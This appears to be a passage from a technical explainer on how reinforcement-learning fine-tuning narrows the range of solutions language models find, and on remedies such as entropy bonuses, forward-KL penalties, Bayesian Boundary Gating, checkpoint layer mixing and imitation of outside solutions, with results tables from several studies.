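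Whether a model "always failed" at a problem depends on the number of tries. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average has a 5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, and an 81% chance in 8,192. Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested the ProRL models with about that many tries. Compared with the base model, the second version gained 48 solutions and lost 175, while both models could reach 2,388. On AIME 2024, an earlier version solved 83.3% of the problems in 8,192 tries, compared with 93.3% for the base model.

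They did confirm that training extended what the model could solve on a few puzzles, such as colouring the points of a graph. They think the base model could already do the individual steps but seldom combined them correctly, or that it produced the right answer in a format the checker rejected. But a model that learns to combine known steps reliably has gained something useful, whether or not one calls it a new ability, because a solution that the base model would find once in a million tries is out of reach in practice.

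Longer training did not remove the limit altogether. NVIDIA's later post *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance stalled or even began to fall. The experiments on both sides of this dispute used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve with larger models and more varied tasks.

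### A trade of breadth for reliability

When the airline's protection level spiralled down, the airline lost revenue, which it was trying to raise. Reinforcement learning aims to raise the chance that a single answer is correct, and that chance usually does rise before levelling off. Most users gain more from this than they lose. On the new problems in Yue and colleagues' experiment, a single answer from the trained model was nearly three times as likely to be correct as one from the base model. The base model was the better choice only for someone who could make a couple of hundred tries and recognise the correct one, as programmers with a good set of tests sometimes can.

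Each gain for a common route makes the rare ones less likely to appear in the next group, so the narrowing reinforces itself. In this it is closest to incomplete learning in pricing, where the seller's favourite price stops producing informative sales. The narrowing becomes a loss if the developer later wants the model to learn harder problems that need an abandoned route, because on-policy training can't reinforce an answer the model no longer writes. Unlike the airline, the developer can easily undo the damage by going back to a saved copy of the base model.

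### Model collapse

Language models can also lose rare content without any rewards. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that each learn from text the previous one wrote. Rare content disappears first, and later models produce increasingly uniform text, which they called *model collapse*.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one document in 1,000 covers an obscure subject, and a model that reproduces its training data faithfully writes 1,000 documents for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them covers the subject, in which case the successor never learns about it. On average, the subject's share doesn't change from one generation to the next, but once it reaches zero it stays there. In the two-route example, by contrast, the average update favours the more likely route.

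Keeping the original data limits the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the training data in each generation with adding the generated data to all earlier data. In a simple model that fits a straight line, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its original level if the data accumulates. Real text helps because it still contains the rare material, whereas a developer using reinforcement learning may have no collection of route B solutions to keep.

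## Keeping reinforcement learning from narrowing a model

The usual reward in this kind of training depends only on whether an answer is correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* points out that the reward therefore doesn't depend on how a model divides its probability among the correct answers. A model that always uses route A earns as much as an equally accurate one that sometimes uses route B. To keep route B, a developer has to change how the model updates, which problems it trains on, or where its solutions come from. Some methods also try to recover lost routes after training.

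### Paying for randomness

The oldest remedy is an *entropy bonus*. The model maximises

average reward + α × *H*,

where *H* is its entropy and α is a small constant. Setting α is difficult. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, used a value of 0.01 to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After about 400 steps, the entropy grew out of control and the answers became long and rambling. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.8%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. But pass@32 on AIME 2024 was only 50.1%, compared with 59.8%. The bonus rewards variety in wrong answers as much as in correct ones, so a more random model can be less likely to find a solution.

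*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests an entropy bonus whose weight, α, adjusts automatically during training. The weight rises slightly whenever the entropy is below a target and falls otherwise, and the bonus applies only below the target. This kept the entropy close to its level before training while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, so a model can improve without losing its randomness.

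A related method adds an entropy term to each token's advantage, so that success counts for more where the model was uncertain. In the same study, this made the collapse worse. This is plausibly because the term reinforces whichever token the model chose, which makes the model less uncertain at that point next time.

### Changing the size of each update

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far, it stops reinforcing a token from a successful answer once those updates have raised the token's probability by a factor of 1.2. A token that started at 80% can therefore reach about 96%, while one that started at 1% can reach only about 1.2%.

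Clip-higher raises the limit to 1.28, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise slightly more. *CE-GPPO* (2025) instead keeps a scaled-down gradient from tokens beyond the limit. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) found that clip-higher did little to prevent entropy collapse when training data was scarce.

Researchers have found that successful tokens cause most of the collapse, while failures tend to raise entropy. *Revisiting Entropy* therefore multiplies the updates from tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version, the weight starts at 0. After each step, it rises by 0.05 if the entropy is at least 0.2 and falls by 0.05 otherwise.

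The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on mathematics. The mathematics scores average five benchmarks, and the last column averages one programming and one instruction-following benchmark. Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues' study of entropy, blocks updates on some tokens that have both high probability and high advantage.

| Method | Entropy | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, pass@64 |
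|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| Entropy-based advantage | 0.02 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 50.7% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Clip-higher | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| Lower weight on successes | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

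The remedies hardly change single-try accuracy. Most of them raise pass@64 in mathematics by two to five points over ordinary GRPO, but so does simply using fresh answers for every update. Outside mathematics, every trained model has a lower pass@64 than the base model, and the worst is clip-higher, which has the highest entropy in the table.

Xu and colleagues try to balance the two kinds of update directly. Their method, OPEFO, uses fresh answers for every update and estimates how much each token's update will change the entropy. If *I* is the sum of the increases and *D* the sum of the decreases, it calculates

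λ = (*D* − *I*)/(*D* + *I*).

It then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. If *D* is 9 and *I* is 1, λ is 0.8 and both sums become 1.8.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO raised average accuracy to 52.4%, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with fresh answers. On AIME 2024, pass@64 was 68.4% instead of 66.5%. Average accuracy for a second model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 50.1% to 51.9%. These gains are small, and AIME has only 30 problems, so two points is less than one problem. For every method, the researchers picked the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best average on the test benchmarks, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. They report that λ averaged about 0.001 over training, so the typical adjustment was a tenth of one per cent, which is surprisingly little for a gain of two points. They don't compare pass@k with the base model's,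 so we can't tell from their results whether OPEFO prevents narrowing or only reduces it.

### Penalties for dropping old answers

The KL penalty in the last section weights each answer by its probability under the trained model. Researchers call this *reverse KL*. An answer that the trained model has stopped giving has almost no weight, so dropping it costs little. *Forward KL* uses the starting model's probabilities as weights:

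Σ π₀(*y*) × ln(π₀(*y*)/π(*y*)).

Suppose the starting model solves an easy problem by route A 95% of the time and by route B 5% of the time. If training cuts route B to one answer in 10,000, reverse KL is 0.051 and forward KL is 0.26. If route B falls to one in a million, forward KL rises to 0.49 while reverse KL stays at 0.051, so only the forward penalty keeps growing as the route disappears.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DPH-RL, which is built on this idea. Before training, the method samples answers from the starting model and separates the problems it nearly always solves from the rest. The model then trains on the harder problems with ordinary reinforcement learning and no penalty. On the easy ones, it gets no reward and trains only to keep the penalty low. With forward KL as the penalty, this amounts to practising its own stored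 answers.

Tests of DPH-RL used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing database queries. DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k and reduced the drop in pass@k from the base model. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could answer only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

DPH-RL protects only what the starting model already does well. In the last section's two-route example, the model began with a 21% chance of success, so DPH-RL would treat that problem as hard and do nothing to preserve route B.

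Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, are more pessimistic about penalties. They prove that if one solution method earns enough more reward than the others, relative to the strength of the penalty, the best policy uses it almost exclusively. This holds for KL and for the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. In their experiments training Qwen and Phi models using GRPO with either penalty, accuracy still dropped suddenly late in training.

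The form of the penalty still matters a great deal. Suppose two methods start out equally likely, one succeeds ten percentage points more often, and the penalty has a strength of 0.01. The best policy then uses the weaker method in about 0.005% of its answers with reverse KL and in almost 5% with forward KL, which is often enough for a large batch to include it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that entropy and KL terms can also make training unstable and limit the gain in reward.

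### Stopping work on solved problems

A developer can also leave the update rule alone and stop training on problems that the model already solves. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates in ordinary training can't improve high-*k* results. If a problem's success rate is *p*, the slope of pass@k with respect to *p* is

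*k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1).

If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, the estimated *p* is 1/8 and pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can make success more reliable but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the approach the model already favours.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems the model solved at least seven times in eight. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

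These totals combine gains and losses. On three benchmarks, the base model failed all 256 tries at 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. After training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711. Some of the gains are probably luck, because the model got only one correct answer on 21 of the 38. But when the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct answer in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two benchmarks. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

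Their remedy, *Bayesian Boundary Gating* (BBG), weights each problem by the slope above, averaged over the plausible values of *p* given how many of the problem's eight answers were correct. The researchers set *k* to 16, which gives a problem with no correct answers a weight of 6.0. Problems with one, two and three correct answers get 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and those with four or more get zero. Unlike ordinary GRPO, BBG also learns from a group of eight wrong answers by making them less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

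The table compares BBG with simpler versions of the same idea on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. For all the trained models, successes counted 0.3 times as much as usual during training.

| Training | Olympiad, pass@1 | Olympiad, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
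| Stop after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skip problems with 6 or more of 8 correct | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

BBG kept all of the base model's breadth, with a loss of one or two points of single-try accuracy. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO, though ten points on that test is only three problems. Yuan and colleagues trained each method once, on a single 7-billion-parameter model. The paper gives the 20-pass method's pass@256 on OlympiadBench as 73.7% in one place and 74.6% in another, so differences of a point or less mean little.

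Choosing problems by their results also has a weakness. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem within 256 tries has a 93% chance of failing all of its first eight. BBG therefore gives its highest weight to many problems that the model can solve occasionally. Generating more answers per problem would better separate these from the problems it can't solve, but would take more computation.

### Routes lost at the first step

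All these remedies try to prevent narrowing. Whether a developer can undo it depends on whether training has destroyed some of the model's methods or only made the model stop using them. Zhou and Li (2026) examined this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For instance, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so they could measure *solution coverage*, the share of all valid solutions that a model finds in a given number of tries.

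Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and gave it 320 tries at each of 150 new puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, but coverage fell 67%, from its peak of 33.7% to 11.1%. The final model still found slightly more solutions than the untrained model, which rarely wrote its answer in a valid format and had a coverage of only 9.7%. In a public series of models trained with GRPO, coverage fell by 43%.

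Zhou and Li compared how likely the model was to write the same valid solutions early and late in PPO training. Most of the change was in the first number and operation, where the average probability of each token fell by a factor of about 90. For later tokens, it fell by a factor of only 1.3.

They then supplied an opening, such as "4 ×", for the model to continue. At step 275, it completed a valid solution with that opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it generated its own opening. Part of this increase is automatic, because the model no longer has to produce the right opening. But at step 50, it completed only 11.3% of the same supplied openings, so training had made it better at finishing these solutions even though it had almost stopped starting them.

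For 28 openings, the model had used the route at step 50 but not once in 320 tries at step 275. When given the opening, the later model succeeded 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one (47.5%), so it could still complete these routes even though it had stopped using them on its own. But in a wider set of 276 openings that the model never used, it succeeded only 8.7% of the time. It may have lost the ability to complete many of those routes, or never had it.

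The model also stopped solving 33 puzzles, producing no correct answer in 2,048 tries at each. Formatting may explain some of this loss, because the model never wrote a readable answer to any of these puzzles in the original test. When the researchers inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, it completed 17.6% of them.

Further on-policy training still misses a hidden route because the model almost never starts it. Of 337 openings that did not appear in 512 tries, 336 did not appear in another 512.

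The evidence for hidden ability is weaker on ordinary mathematics problems. Zhou and Li gave a trained 7-billion-parameter model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had not. The trained model then reached a correct solution 85% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 71% of the time on harder problems. But it still had hundreds of tokens to write after the first calculation, so it could have returned to its usual method.

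### Mixing in an earlier checkpoint

If the ability is still there, a developer may be able to recover it without more training. Zhou and Li took the PPO model at step 275 and replaced the parameters in layers 20 to 28, near its output, with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. They chose the settings on 50 puzzles and tested them on the other 100, with 64 tries per puzzle.

| Method | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
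|---|---|---|
| Model at step 275 | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| More random sampling | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Mixed layers | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the tries from each checkpoint | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Mixing the layers raised coverage by 37%, with no sign of a loss in accuracy, and requires only a saved file. Dividing the tries between the two checkpoints found more solutions, but lowered the average accuracy because the early model was much worse. Asking the model to use a different method had little effect.

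Coverage with mixed layers was still low, so the method recovered only a small part of what training had hidden. It also depends on choosing a good earlier checkpoint. In Countdown, a program can find the step at which coverage was highest, but for most problems nobody has a complete list of solutions to measure coverage against.

### Solutions from outside the model

Another source can supply answers that the model doesn't write. Zhou and Li trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate solutions from their puzzle-solving program and compared them with the public GRPO model trained from the same base.

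| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |
| Imitation, one solution per puzzle | 12.0% | 85.6% | 47.1% |
| Imitation, up to four | 33.3% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| Imitation, up to eight | 29.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |

Imitation produced far more breadth than reinforcement learning but less single-try accuracy. Reinforcement learning still concentrated the policy when it started from a broader model trained by imitation. After another 500 steps of GRPO, the entropy of the model trained on up to four solutions fell to 0.085.

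Training on solutions from a stronger model may do more to prevent narrowing. Zhou and Li tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, on six mathematics benchmarks and measured a pass@1 of 52.6% and a pass@64 of 79.5%. A Qwen model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 51.0% and 76.0%. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stronger model's solutions. In a smaller model that had learned from another model's solutions, later reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on a set of competition problems from 63.3% to 73.2% and left pass@64 at 95.5%.

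Outside help can also consist of hints. Huang and colleagues propose *Mesh Learning*, in which a second language model names several methods for solving each problem but does no calculations. The model in training tries each method, and an extra term in the training objective keeps any one method from dominating. After training, the model gets no hints. They report accuracy gains over other training methods of up to 13.4 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi.

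### Entropy, cost and scale

Entropy is a poor measure of the breadth these remedies are meant to protect. *Revisiting Entropy* found that its correlation with pass@64 during training ranged from 0.59 on one mathematics benchmark to −0.32 on instruction following. Zhou and Li found that reinforcement learning reduced the entropy of a 14-billion-parameter model's first calculations by 41%, while the model's pass@64 stayed at 77.4%. A fall in entropy is worth investigating, but developers should measure breadth by pass@k on new problems, with k set to the number of tries the intended use allows.

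The computation a remedy needs also matters, and these studies mostly compare methods at the same number of training steps, not the same amount of generated text. OPEFO's answers kept getting longer during training, which increases the computation per step. BBG has to generate answers to problems before it can tell which ones to skip, and it may need extra problems to fill a batch. Ordinary GRPO might also improve if it could use the same computation to generate more answers per problem. Early stopping avoids three quarters of the training and recovers much of the lost breadth, so among remedies for an existing training setup, it is the natural one to try first.

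Most of these experiments used Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and trained them on mathematics. A larger model may start with more ways to reach a solution, and training on varied tasks may keep more of them in use. The size of any gain could therefore be quite different in the largest models, even if the bias toward likely answers is the same.

Frontier models solved open mathematical problems in 2026, including some that had resisted mathematicians for decades. If training narrowed these models, it did not prevent them from finding new proofs. But their developers have not published the full training methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the success came from the base model, other models' solutions, reinforcement learning, or many attempts at the same problem. Only one attempt at a proof has to succeed, and a checker can discard the failures, so a method with a tiny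 chance of success per attempt can still work if the developer runs enough of them. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing the same model before and after that stage of training, on the same problems and with the same number of attempts.
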